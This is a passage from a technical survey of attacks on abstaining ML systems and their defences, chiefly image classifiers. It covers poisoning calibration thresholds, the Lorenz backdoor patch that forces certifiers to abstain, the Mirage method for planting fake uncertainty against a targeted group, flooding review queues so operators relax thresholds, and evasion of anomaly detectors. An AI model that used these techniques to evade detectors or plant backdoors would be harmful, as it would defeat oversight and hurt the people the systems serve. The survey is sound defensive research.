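An attacker who can't change the model may still be able to change the threshold. Operators often set it so that a small share of held-out ordinary inputs, say 1 per cent, score above it. With 1,000 of these calibration inputs, the threshold is the 11th-highest score, so ten inputs score above it.

If an attacker adds 11 inputs with enormous scores, the threshold is still the 11th-highest score, because one per cent of 1,011 is about ten. That score now belongs to a planted input, so the attacker can set the threshold as high as they like. If the operator had aimed for a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, two planted inputs would have been enough. A lower target false-alarm rate therefore makes the trigger easier to disable in this way.

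Making the threshold too strict is much harder. The attacker has to add inputs with very low scores, so that the highest-scoring 1 per cent of the enlarged set includes more of the genuine inputs. With 1,000 genuine inputs, the attacker must plant another 1,000 to raise the refusal rate for ordinary inputs from 1 to 2 per cent, and 9,000 in total to raise it to 10 per cent.

A trigger with a fixed α needs no calibration data if its tail probabilities are accurate. Trained detectors seldom provide accurate tail probabilities, so their operators have to calibrate them. If operators continually recalibrate on recent inputs, an attacker can influence the threshold just by using the system.

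### A patch that forces abstention

Planted data are poorly suited to making ordinary inputs look improbable, but they can force abstentions in systems that abstain for other reasons. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) attacked systems that abstain unless they can prove that a prediction is stable.

In such a system, a certifier tries to prove that no change within a given perturbation budget would alter the network's label. It calculates a lower limit on the score of the predicted class and an upper limit on every other score. If the predicted class always scores at least 4 and no other class can exceed 3, the label is safe. If the upper limit for another class is 5, the proof fails and the system abstains. The limits are conservative, so the system may abstain even when no change within the budget would alter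 the label.

The attacker plants a backdoor, a hidden weakness that a particular pattern activates, by adding images to the training data. Each has a small white patch in one corner and a random label. The patch doesn't predict any label, so the network learns to give patched images similar scores for several classes. The certifier can't prove that such predictions are stable. Once the system is running, the attacker can force an abstention by adding the patch to an image. The backdoor barely changes how the system treats images without the patch, so an operator's tests are unlikely to reveal it.

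Lorenz and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits and on GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs. They planted one image for every 100 genuine ones. The table shows abstention rates in per cent for budgets of 0.02 on MNIST and 0.005 on GTSRB, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Adversarial training trains the model on attacked images, and provable training optimises the certifier's own limits.

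| Data and training | Clean network, patched images | Poisoned network, no patch | Poisoned network, patched images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 11.7 | 13.4 | 84.4 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 7.7 | 8.5 | 84.3 |
| MNIST, provable | 2.8 | 2.8 | 66.2 |
| GTSRB, ordinary | 52.7 | 61.6 | 86.9 |
| GTSRB, adversarial | 36.9 | 43.6 | 82.5 |
| GTSRB, provable | 17.0 | 17.8 | 59.2 |

According to the paper's abstract, poisoning 1 per cent of the data can reduce the share of certified predictions by up to 95 percentage points. In the detailed results, the largest reduction from poisoned data is about 85 points. The 95-point reduction comes from a stronger attack in which the attacker, such as a dishonest supplier, trains the network and adds a penalty whenever the certifier succeeds on a patched image. That network still labelled 98.6 per cent of patched digits correctly, but at a budget of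 0.05 the certifier could not prove any of those predictions stable.

The results for poisoned data also vary between tests. The reduction of 85 points comes from a test that used the same settings as the table's first row but gave an abstention rate of 96.5 per cent instead of 84.4. In that test, the rate was still 91.1 per cent with half as much poisoned data.

With provable training at a budget of 0.05, the system abstained on only 6.4 per cent of patched digits. This low rate does not show that the training defeated the attack, because most of the certified answers at this budget must have been wrong. Across the five budgets tested, networks with provable training labelled an average of just 8.8 per cent of patched digits correctly. Lorenz and colleagues suspect that this kind of training rewards stable answers so strongly that the network settles on an arbitrary label.

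The damage depends on the fallback. If the network takes 0.01 seconds per image and a human review takes 30 seconds, the first row of the table implies that the average time for patched images rises from 3.5 to 25 seconds. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a fallback must handle the system's full load, not just occasional difficult cases.

The attacker also has to get the patch into other people's inputs. Lorenz and colleagues suggest stickers on traffic signs, which would make self-driving cars hand control back to their drivers. In another of their examples, an app store scans new apps for malware and sends uncertain cases to human reviewers. An attacker could hide the pattern in a widely used software library, and the apps that include it would all need manual review.

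The same poisoned data would probably have the opposite effect on a test of fit. A model of how images arise would learn that some images have a white patch, so patched images would fit the model better. An attacker would need to control the training itself, as in the stronger attack, to make patched images set off a misfit trigger.

### Refusals by design

The owner of a system has that control and may want the system to refuse certain people. *Confidential Guardian* gives the example of a lender that wants to avoid a particular group. Rejecting its members openly could attract regulators' attention. If the lender instead makes the model report uncertainty about them, it can send them through a long review that many will abandon, and the refusals will look like honest caution.

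The paper's method, Mirage, trains the model differently on people inside and outside the chosen group. Outside the group, it uses the standard objective of giving the correct label a high probability. Inside the group, it minimises the relative entropy between the model's probabilities and a fixed target. With L possible labels and a margin m between 0 and 1, the target is

correct label: m + (1 − m)/L

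every other label: (1 − m)/L.

With two labels and a margin of 0.2, the correct label gets 0.6 and the other gets 0.4. The model still correctly predicts that an applicant will repay, so an audit of its accuracy finds nothing wrong, but a lender that requires a confidence of 0.9 abstains.

An owner can also edit a trained network by hand. *Confidential Guardian* proves that extra neurons can detect whether an input falls within chosen limits, such as an age below 35 and a credit score below 600, and add fixed amounts to the class scores only when it does. If the scores are 5 for "will repay" and 1 for "will not", adding 3.6 to the "will not" score lowers the confidence in "will repay" from 0.98 to 0.60. Controlling the confidence precisely takes many extra neurons, so the paper's experiments use Mirage instead.

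The researchers took networks whose confidence was already reliable and trained them further with Mirage. In CIFAR-100, where the network had to recognise trees, they targeted willows. In UTKFace, a set of photographs for estimating age, they targeted white men. In Credit, which concerns loan repayment, they targeted applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. In Adult, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, they targeted married people in professional jobs.

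| Data set | Group's share of data (%) | Accuracy in group before (%) | Accuracy in group after (%) | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Error at the targeted confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 92.0 | 92.2 | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.58 |
| UTKFace | 22.9 | 61.7 | 61.8 | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.33 |
| Credit | 2.2 | 93.6 | 93.7 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.11 |
| Adult | 8.4 | 76.3 | 76.3 | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.09 |

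Accuracy hardly changed within the groups or overall, but confidence no longer matched accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, for example, 60 per cent of predictions made with a confidence of 0.6 are correct. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions with similar confidence, with more weight for fuller bins.

This average can miss a small group. Willows make up only 1 per cent of the CIFAR-100 images, so changing the model's confidence on them alone could move the average by at most 0.02. The reported rise of 0.116 suggests that the extra training also changed its confidence on other images. The last column is more informative because it gives the gap in the bin where Mirage puts the group, but other cases in that bin can still partly hide the group. In the Credit data, a group with a confidence of about 0.6 and an accuracy of 94 per cent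 should produce a gap of about 0.34. The reported gap is only 0.11, presumably because the bin also contains applicants whose cases really are uncertain.

### An audit that keeps the model secret

The proposed remedy, also called Confidential Guardian, checks the gap in every bin. The difficulty is that the owner wants to keep the model secret but can't be trusted to report its confidence truthfully. The audit solves this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else:

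1. The auditor provides a reference set of inputs with correct labels.
2. The owner commits to a model, which fixes its weights without disclosing them.
3. The owner proves that this model produced the stated probabilities for each reference input.
4. The proof sorts the predictions into bins and compares average confidence with accuracy in each.
5. The auditor learns only whether every gap is below an agreed limit.

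Step 3 alone would not be enough, because a model with artificial uncertainty can compute its outputs honestly. The dishonesty is in its weights.

The audit works only if the reference set contains enough people from the targeted group. Mirage became much harder to detect as the researchers removed more of the group from the set. In the Credit data, the full reference set of 9,000 applicants contains about 194 from the group, while a random set of 500 would contain about 11. The auditor doesn't have to know which group the owner has targeted, but the set has to cover every group the owner might target. The auditor also needs data the owner has not seen. The protocol can use a secret reference set supplied by the owner, but then the auditor must trust the owner to choose a representative one.

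A failed audit doesn't prove bad intent, because models can be poorly calibrated by accident. A dishonest owner can make detection harder by choosing a larger margin. In the Credit data, raising the margin from 0.2 to 0.8 reduced the gap in the targeted bin from 0.11 to 0.04. But the model's confidence for the group then overlapped much more with its confidence for everyone else, so the lender could no longer refuse the group without refusing many other applicants.

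The time and communication needed for the proof depend on the size of the model. On a laptop, the proof took 0.42 seconds per applicant in the Credit data, or about an hour for the full reference set. For the UTKFace network, the researchers estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per photograph. At that rate, the full set of 4,741 photographs would take 18 days and about 6 terabytes of communication.

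An owner could abuse a misfit trigger in a similar way by leaving out the hypothesis that explains the chosen group. A calibration audit might miss this, because it compares confidence with correct labels and doesn't examine fit. The auditor would have to measure how often the trigger refuses ordinary members of each group. If the hypotheses include the right one for a group, the trigger should refuse at most a fraction α of its members. A higher rate would mean that the hypotheses describe the group badly, but the auditor couldn't tell from the rate whether the owner intended this or had too little data on the group.

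## What can theory guarantee against both attacks at once?

A useful guarantee has to limit both errors on the attacker's inputs and abstentions on ordinary inputs. Otherwise, a useless system could satisfy it by always abstaining, which prevents evasion, or by never abstaining, which prevents jamming. Learning theorists have proved several such guarantees, and the simplest concerns a single cut-off on a line.

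### Learning a cut-off

Suppose a test for contamination gives a reading between 0 and 1, and every sample above some unknown cut-off is contaminated. A system has 99 random samples with correct labels. The highest clean reading is 0.48 and the lowest contaminated reading is 0.51. The system answers "clean" up to 0.48 and "contaminated" from 0.51, and abstains in between.

No input can make this system give a wrong answer. The cut-off lies somewhere between 0.48 and 0.51, so a reading outside that range has only one possible label. If an attacker submits a reading inside the range, the system abstains.

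The system also seldom abstains on ordinary samples. When a new random sample is pooled with the 99 labelled ones, it falls in the gap only if it has the highest clean reading or the lowest contaminated reading of all 100. Each of the 100 is equally likely to be the new one, so the system abstains with probability at most 2 per cent. With n labelled samples, the probability is at most 2/(n + 1), whatever the distribution of the readings.

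*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) proves this for a stream of inputs in which the system learns the correct label after each answer. The gap shrinks as labels accumulate, so on average the system abstains on at most about 19 of the first 10,000 ordinary inputs. An attacker can add any number of inputs to the stream, but correctly labeled inputs can only narrow the gap.

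The proof that the system makes no errors depends on there being a true cut-off. Without one, we can infer nothing about a sample at 0.3 from a clean sample at 0.48. Suppose that samples above 0.9 are clean, because something other than contamination produces such high readings, and that ordinary samples never reach 0.9. The 99 samples would look the same, and the system would still abstain on at most 2 per cent of ordinary samples. But an attacker who submits a reading of 0.95 would get the wrong answer every time, because every cut-off between 0.48 and 0.51 labels that reading contaminated and the system would not abstain.

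### When the attacker can choose every test input

Requiring certainty causes too many abstentions as soon as the rule is slightly more complicated. Suppose contaminated samples have readings within some unknown interval, and all 99 labelled samples are clean. A very narrow interval could contain almost any new reading without containing a labelled one, so a system that answers only when it is certain has to abstain on nearly everything. A useful system must therefore risk some errors, and an attacker who finds an input that causes one can submit it repeatedly.

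Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, get around this by waiting for a whole batch of test inputs before deciding which to reject. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Choose a rule h that fits all the labelled examples.
2. Look for a rival rule that agrees with h on every labelled example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only those not yet rejected.
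3. If there is one, reject every input on which the two rules disagree, and return to step 2.
4. If there is none, use h to label the remaining inputs.

If h were wrong about more than a fraction ε of the remaining test inputs, the true rule would be a suitable rival, so the algorithm could not have stopped. The algorithm also never rejects a labelled example, so it seldom rejects ordinary test inputs, which come from the same source.

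The attacker in this model knows h, the labelled data and the original test inputs, and can replace as many of the test inputs as they like with anything at all. With n labelled examples and n test inputs, the following limit applies both to the share of wrong answers and to the share of the original test inputs that the system would reject. It holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

√((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

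Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. It is 1 for cut-offs and 2 for intervals. For intervals with 10,000 labelled examples and 99 per cent assurance, the limit is 7.6 per cent. Reducing it to 1 per cent takes more than 800,000 labelled examples and as many test inputs. If d were 100,000, even a limit of 10 per cent would take about 600 million of each, and d can be far higher for a large neural network.

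A better algorithm would not help much in general. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some sets of rules, no algorithm can shrink the total of errors and rejections faster than √(d/n), so halving that total takes about four times as much data. When neither an attacker nor anything else changes the inputs, errors shrink faster, as d/n.

They also tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. A simulated attacker found one misclassified image for each of eight letters and submitted 3,000 copies of each image, with one pixel slightly changed in each copy. SelectiveNet, which evaluates each image separately, got the copies wrong. The simplified method trained a second classifier to tell test images from training images, and rejected those it clearly identified as test images. At a suitable threshold, the method made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters.

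The guarantee covers forced abstention only in part, because it limits rejections only among ordinary inputs that the attacker leaves alone. If an attacker alters 30 per cent of the inputs, the system may reject all of them, plus untouched inputs making up as much as 7.6 per cent of the batch.

The guarantee also weakens if no available rule is exactly right. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the best rule has an error rate of up to η on both the ordinary inputs and the test inputs, no method can guarantee to keep both errors and rejections below √(η/8). If η is 2 per cent, that limit is 5 per cent. This figure assumes that the best rule is right on at least 98 per cent of the attacker's test inputs. An attacker who submits only readings of 0.95 to the cut-off system makes the best rule wrong on every test input, so η is 1 and the result offers no protection.

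### Attacks mixed into a stream

Many systems have to answer each input as it arrives instead of waiting for a batch. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, study a stream of random inputs into which an attacker can insert any number of inputs of any kind. The system learns the correct label after each answer, but never learns which inputs the attacker inserted. Its total error is the number of wrong answers on all inputs plus the number of abstentions on ordinary inputs, so abstaining on an inserted input adds no error.

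Rules made of intervals again show why the system should risk some errors. Suppose the system abstains only when the nearest labelled readings on either side have different labels, and otherwise gives the label they share. Each wrong answer then reveals an interval the system had missed, so if the true rule has two intervals, the system can make at most two mistakes, however long the attack lasts.

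Goel and colleagues generalise this idea for systems that know the distribution of ordinary inputs. A set of k points is shattered if the rules that fit all the labels so far can still label the set in every possible way. The probability that k fresh random inputs are shattered measures how much the system has left to learn. For each new input, the system calculates what this probability would become under each possible label. If both results are at least 60 per cent of the current value, it abstains. Otherwise, it gives the label with the higher result. A wrong answer then cuts the probability by at least 40 per cent, which limits the number of wrong answers. When the probability becomes small enough, the system reduces k by one and continues.

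Over T inputs, the method makes at most d² log T wrong answers on average and abstains on at most 6d ordinary inputs. For intervals and 10,000 inputs, the bounds are about 37 wrong answers and 12 abstentions on ordinary inputs, no matter how many inputs the attacker supplies.

A system that doesn't know the distribution has a harder task, because its past inputs may come mostly from the attacker. Goel and colleagues solve it only for rules with a VC dimension of 1 and for axis-aligned rectangles, and leave the general case open. With a VC dimension of 1 and 10,000 inputs, the limits are about 610 wrong answers and 300 abstentions.

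In their proof, an ordinary input is attackable if the attacker could make the system abstain on it by inserting the right examples beforehand. They show that any set of inputs contains at most m attackable ones, where m is a setting of the algorithm. Each of the i ordinary inputs so far is equally likely to be the latest, so the chance that the latest one is attackable is at most m/i. A higher m means fewer wrong answers but more abstentions.

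This guarantee limits how much an attacker can force abstention by planting data, provided the labels are correct. It doesn't limit what an attacker can do by altering an ordinary input, because the altered version counts as planted data and the system can abstain on it without penalty.

Heinzler corrects some of the arguments in Goel and colleagues' paper. For example, they put the chance of landing in the gap of the cut-off example at no more than 1/n, which is about half the true limit. Heinzler also extends the cut-off result to noisy labels, where a single wrong label can rule out the true cut-off. If somebody wrongly recorded a sample with a reading of 0.3 as contaminated, the system would conclude that the cut-off is below 0.3. The extension covers only cut-offs with randomly flipped labels, so it still assumes that a true cut-off exists.

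### A larger abstention zone

Abstaining more often makes a system harder to evade but less useful. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that this trade-off is unavoidable for a classifier with two classes and a fixed decision boundary. Wherever the designer puts the abstention region, enlarging it always raises the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong or refuses (the nominal error) and lowers the share of altered inputs that it accepts and gets wrong (the adversarial error).

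For example, suppose two equally likely classes produce normally distributed readings with means of 10 and 14 and a standard deviation of 1. The classifier's boundary is at 12, and the attacker moves every reading by 1 towards the other class.

| Abstains between | Nominal error (%) | Adversarial error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| never abstains | 2.3 | 15.9 |
| 11.5 and 12.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 11 and 13 | 15.9 | 2.3 |

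The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. Refusing more inputs can't reduce the nominal error, because a refusal counts the same as a mistake, and it can't increase the adversarial error, because refusing an altered input doesn't count as an error. The theorem doesn't set a minimum for the two errors combined. In the cut-off example, more labelled data shrinks the abstention region without causing any errors, because the system learns more precisely where the boundary is.

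### A strong detector implies a strong classifier

Detecting an altered input seems easier than working out its correct label. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that it is not much easier if the system has unlimited computing time. Suppose a detector labels an original input correctly and, for every change of up to ε, either gives the correct label or rejects the input. One can then build a classifier that never rejects anything and is correct for every change of up to ε/2:

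1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search all points within ε/2 of the input for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that point.

The search always succeeds, because the detector accepts the original input, which is within ε/2 of the altered one. Any other point the search finds is also within ε/2 of the altered input, so it is within ε of the original, where every label the detector gives is correct.

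Conversely, if a classifier is correct for all changes of up to ε/2, one can use it to build a detector for changes of up to ε. The detector rejects an input whenever the classifier gives a different label to some point within ε/2 of it. It may also reject some unaltered inputs that the classifier labels correctly.

The construction is too slow to be a practical defence because it searches all the points around an image. Tramèr uses it to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. It needs no extra training data, and he cites evidence that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. A claim about a detector is therefore suspect if it implies an unbelievably good classifier, even a slow one.

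The robustness claimed for 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far more robust than the best known at the time. One detector was reported to have 75 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes with a Euclidean norm of up to 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75 per cent accuracy for changes half that size, 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30 per cent. Another was reported to withstand changes to MNIST digits larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. Most of these detectors had not been tested against adaptive attacks. For certified detectors, the published results came within two percentage points of what the theorem predicts.

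### Charging for refusals

All these results let a system refuse an altered input without penalty, however small the change. A detector can therefore score well even if tiny changes easily make it refuse. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, found a clear example in CCAT, a detector trained to have low confidence in attacked images. On MNIST, CCAT refused only 1.82 per cent of unaltered digits, and by the usual measure of robustness it withstood changes of up to 0.4 per pixel for 75.5 per cent of digits. But changes of at most 0.02 per pixel could make it refuse 99.3 per cent of digits.

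One proposal penalizes each refusal according to how much the input was changed. Refusing an unaltered input carries a penalty of 1, the same as a wrong answer, and the penalty never rises as the change gets larger. In the "step" version, the penalty is 1 for changes up to a chosen size and zero beyond it. In the "ramp" version, it falls smoothly to zero at the largest change the attacker is allowed. The attacker picks whichever allowed change gives the system the highest penalty.

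Whether an option to refuse still helps depends on how far inputs lie from the decision boundary. Suppose every input is at least 6 units from the boundary and the attacker's budget is 8. A classifier that always answers can fail for any input less than 8 units away. Now let it refuse everything within 2 units of the boundary:

- A change of up to 4 leaves the input at least 2 units from the boundary, so the system can still answer correctly.
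- A larger change may bring the input into the refusal zone.
- Even a change of 8 takes the input at most 2 units past the boundary, where the system still refuses.

The system never gives a wrong answer, and it refuses only after changes of more than 4. If refusals after smaller changes count as a loss of 1 and all other refusals count as 0, the system has no loss. If every refusal within the budget counts as much as a wrong answer, refusing has no advantage over guessing.

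Chen and colleagues turned this into a practical method called consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR). CPR runs a short PGD attack on each input and refuses if the attack changes the label, because it can't measure the distance to the boundary exactly. They tested it against several attacks designed for it, with a budget of 0.3 per pixel on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The table shows the percentage of images on which the attacker caused a wrong answer or a penalized refusal. In the columns that penalize refusals, the penalty is 1 for changes of up to a tenth of the budget.

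| Method | MNIST, refusals free | MNIST, refusals charged | CIFAR-10, refusals free | CIFAR-10, refusals charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a confidence threshold | 8.4 | 8.5 | 50.0 | 50.1 |
| TRADES with a confidence threshold | 6.0 | 6.1 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| CCAT | 16.8 | 100.0 | 72.3 | 100.0 |
| TRADES with CPR | 4.2 | 4.2 | 42.9 | 42.9 |

CPR had the best results of these four, but attackers still succeeded on 43 per cent of CIFAR-10 images. The CIFAR-10 test also penalised refusals only for changes of up to 0.8/255, less than one step on the usual scale of colour values, so it required little resistance to forced abstention. When a ramp-shaped penalty also covered refusals after larger changes, CPR did worse on MNIST than TRADES with a confidence threshold (a loss of 0.130 compared with 0.075). CPR tends to refuse digits after large changes, including some that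 are still easy to classify.

### How much of this applies to a misfit trigger?

A misfit trigger also cannot guarantee protection against both attacks if some ordinary input and some anomaly are less than 2ε apart, where ε is the largest change an attacker can make to an input. The attacker can then move either one to the point halfway between them. Evasion succeeds if the trigger accepts that point, and forced abstention succeeds if it refuses. In the sensor example, the trigger accepts readings up to 17.29. For full protection against changes of up to 3, every ordinary reading would have to be at most 14.29 and every high anomaly above 20.29.

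Abstaining can't solve this problem, because the attacker is trying to influence the choice between accepting and refusing. A trigger that must resist both attacks is in effect a robust classifier with two classes, "ordinary" and "anomalous". The designer therefore faces the difficulty of building a robust classifier, usually without examples of one of the classes. Tramèr's theorem does not apply directly, because it concerns altered inputs that have a correct label, and a disguised anomaly may not have one.

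The guarantees for batches and streams are stronger, but they assume that the true rule is among those the system considers, or at least that one of its rules is nearly right even about the attacker's inputs. A misfit trigger is meant to detect when such an assumption is false. The guarantee for Bengio and colleagues' proposed guardrail depends on the same kind of assumption.

The algorithms also respond to disagreement among the rules, not to poor fit. The remaining cut-offs all give the reading of 0.95 the same wrong label, so checking for disagreement does not flag it.

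One remedy is to consider more rules. A system that learned intervals instead of cut-offs would allow for the possibility that contamination might end somewhere above the highest contaminated reading in its data. If that reading was 0.89, the system would abstain at 0.95. But allowing intervals raises the VC dimension from 1 to 2, and each further addition increases the amount of data needed, the number of abstentions, or both.

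A test of fit could also catch the reading of 0.95 if the system had a model of the readings, because ordinary samples never go above 0.9. With only one measurement, labelled samples will soon reveal any failure of the cut-off rule where ordinary readings are common, and the system can use the test of fit to refuse inputs where they are rare. With thousands of measurements, telling which inputs are rare is much harder, as the failures of density models show. None of the guarantees above covers a system that combines the two tests when the true rule is missing.

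## Which defences hold up, and what do they cost?

The easiest defence is to move the threshold, which needs no retraining and takes effect at once. But a stricter threshold helps an attacker who wants abstentions, and a more lenient one helps an attacker who wants an anomaly accepted. To resist both, an operator has to improve the misfit score or change other parts of the system, such as the sensors, the review queue and the fallback.

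### The threshold and the review queue

The expected daily loss from a trigger is

loss = c_R × (number of ordinary inputs refused) + c_A × (number of anomalies accepted),

where c_R is the cost of refusing an ordinary input and c_A is the cost of acting on an anomaly. Raising the threshold shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. At the best threshold, a slight increase saves exactly as much on refusals as it adds in accepted anomalies.

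Suppose a system receives 10,000 ordinary requests and two anomalies a day. The misfit scores of ordinary requests are normally distributed around 0 and those of anomalies around 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. Refusing a request causes a loss of 1 unit, and accepting an anomaly causes a loss of 1,000. In an evasion attack, the attacker lowers each anomaly's score by 1.5.

| False-alarm rate (%) | Ordinary requests refused per day | Anomalies accepted, no attack (%) | Anomalies accepted, evasion (%) | Loss, no attack | Loss, evasion |
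|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 2.6 | 33 | 252 | 856 |
| 1 | 100 | 4.7 | 43 | 194 | 962 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 7.7 | 53 | 204 | 1,111 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 18 | 72 | 373 | 1,455 |

Without an attack, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is close to the best choice. An operator who expects evasion should accept a higher rate, because disguised anomalies have scores closer to those of ordinary inputs.

Suppose that people review the refused requests and can handle 200 a day. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent gives them about 100 cases a day. If an attacker submits another 150 odd-looking requests a day, the total rises to 250 and the backlog grows by 50 a day. After four weeks it reaches 1,400 cases, which is a full week's work. If each review takes ten minutes, the attacker's requests add 25 hours of review work a day.

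The operator can bring the queue back to 200 by relaxing the threshold to a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent, which leaves 50 ordinary cases and the attacker's 150. The attacker's requests stay in the queue because the attacker can make their scores arbitrarily high. But 53 per cent of disguised anomalies then get through, up from 43 per cent. If the attacker submits 190 requests, there is room for only ten ordinary cases, and the share of disguised anomalies that gets through rises to 72 per cent. Someone planning an evasion attack could therefore flood the reviewers first and wait for the operator to relax the threshold.

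### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training for a detector usually means altering a large collection of unrelated images to look ordinary, then training the network to give them high misfit scores anyway. ALOE and ATD, two of the detectors in the retest by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, are trained this way.

In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) set each detector's threshold to accept 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images and counted how many images from six other sources it also accepted. Without an attack, ATD accepted 27.5 per cent of these images, ten points worse than the 17.5 per cent for a Mahalanobis detector without adversarial training. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, ATD accepted 57.0 per cent, 18 points better than the Mahalanobis detector's 75.0 per cent. ATD also needs a collection of outliers to train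 on, in this case photographs of food, and nobody can collect examples of every anomaly that might turn up.

Li and colleagues propose a detector, SaGD, that needs no outliers. Its network maps each image into two curved spaces, where training draws images of the same class together. The misfit score is the distance from an image's features to one of its nearest neighbours among the training images, so it is closer to a test of fit than a confidence score is. Training on attacked images can make learning difficult because the network's error can become very sensitive to small changes in its weights. SaGD therefore looks for weights where such changes have fairly little effect on the error.

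SaGD seems to provide protection with almost no loss of performance. On CIFAR-10 it accepted 22.5 per cent of foreign images without an attack and 28.7 per cent under PGD, while the same design without adversarial training accepted 22.8 and 73.2 per cent. The CIFAR-100 results give reason for doubt, however. SaGD accepted 50.9 per cent of foreign images without an attack, and four of the five attacks lowered this figure, with PGD reducing it to 48.3 per cent. A competent attack on the detector can't lower the acceptance rate, because the attacker can always leave an image unchanged.

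The likely explanation is that the attacks, which came from a software toolbox, were designed to make classifiers give wrong answers. Li and colleagues report none that targeted the distance score. They describe some further tests as adaptive, but the "adaptive" PGD among them adjusts its step size and does not change its objective to target the defence. Azizmalayeri and colleagues had found that attacking a classifier is a poor test of a detector, so SaGD's resistance to an attacker who knows its score is still unknown. SaGD's performance also depends on the attack used in training. Trained on PGD instead of an attack called Jitter, it accepted 87 per cent of unaltered foreign images.

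Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, attacked their own defence directly. They leave the classifier unchanged and train a copy of it, the verifier, on images designed to fool both networks. The system abstains if the verifier gives a low probability to the classifier's chosen label. In their test, the attacker knows this rule and tries to get a wrong label past both networks.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, about 57 per cent of the images that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier. Two kinds of attack that the verifier was not trained on did no better than the one it was trained on. An attack limited by Euclidean distance, with a budget of 3.0, got 96 per cent past it. That attack's larger budget makes the comparison less damning, since changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of only 1.74. On STL-10, whose images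 are larger (96 by 96 pixels), the same change gives a distance of 5.2. The Euclidean attack did worse than the others there, with 38 per cent getting through against 51.

These results are for a threshold that refuses about 5 per cent of ordinary images. In the example above, that would produce about 500 cases a day for reviewers who can handle 200. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the verifier caught only 22 per cent of the attacks on CIFAR-10. Other drawbacks are modest, since the classifier keeps its accuracy and each image needs one pass through a second network. The tests cover evasion by images with altered labels. They do not include anomalies from other sources or attempts to force abstention, although an attacker could presumably try to make the verifier disagree with a correct label.

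### Does protecting the label also protect the uncertainty?

Most adversarial training aims only to keep the predicted label correct. Ledda and colleagues argued in 2024 that it also makes uncertainty estimates harder to manipulate with common attacks, even without a special defence. They supported this with a theoretical analysis and tests of publicly available robust models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

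Their explanation is that adversarial training makes a network less confident. If the true probability of "cat" is 0.95, a standard network learns to predict about that, whereas an adversarially trained one predicts a lower figure. Its predictions therefore start with higher entropy, and the range of entropies an attacker can reach from a given input (the uncertainty span) is narrower. This should help against both attacks, because an attacker can't lower or raise the entropy as far.

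The span over which an attacker can move the score has to be small compared with the gap between the inputs that the system should accept and those it should refuse. Suppose that on a standard network, right answers have an entropy of 0.2 bits and wrong ones 1.5, and an attacker can move either by 1 bit. With the threshold halfway between them, at 0.85, the attacker can push right answers above it and wrong ones below it. Now suppose that after adversarial training the entropies are 1.0 and 1.2, the threshold is 1.1, and the attacker can move the entropies by only 0.2. The span is five times narrower, but both attacks still succeed because the gap has shrunk from 1.3 bits to 0.2.

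Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, examined this ranking directly. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with six existing methods and tested them on ordinary images and under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with a budget of 8/255. They measured accuracy and AUGRC, the share of all inputs that a system accepts and gets wrong, averaged over every level of coverage. A lower AUGRC is better.

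| Training method | Accuracy (%) | AUGRC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 68.05 | 7.85 |
| The same, with perturbed weights | 68.07 | 8.02 |
| IKL-AT | 69.90 | 8.00 |
| TRADES, with perturbed weights | 70.29 | 7.68 |
| EV-AT | 71.84 | 6.52 |

The figures are averages over ordinary and attacked images. IKL-AT, which penalises differences between the predictions for original and attacked images, is more accurate than standard adversarial training but slightly worse at ranking its own errors. Gaps of about 0.15 are small compared with the variation between training runs, so the results are stronger evidence that accuracy gains do not improve the ranking than that they worsen it. Absolute performance is poor. If an operator tolerates an error rate of 5 per cent, three of the better existing methods could answer only 18 to 26 per cent of the attacked images.

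Sournac and colleagues propose EV-AT, or evidential adversarial training. Its network produces a non-negative amount of evidence for each class. Adding 1 to each amount and dividing by the new total gives the probabilities. With three classes, evidence of 17, 0 and 0 becomes 18, 1 and 1, so the first class gets a probability of 0.9. With no evidence, every class gets one third. During training, an attack searches for the image within the budget that most changes the logarithms of these amounts, and the network learns to keep them stable.

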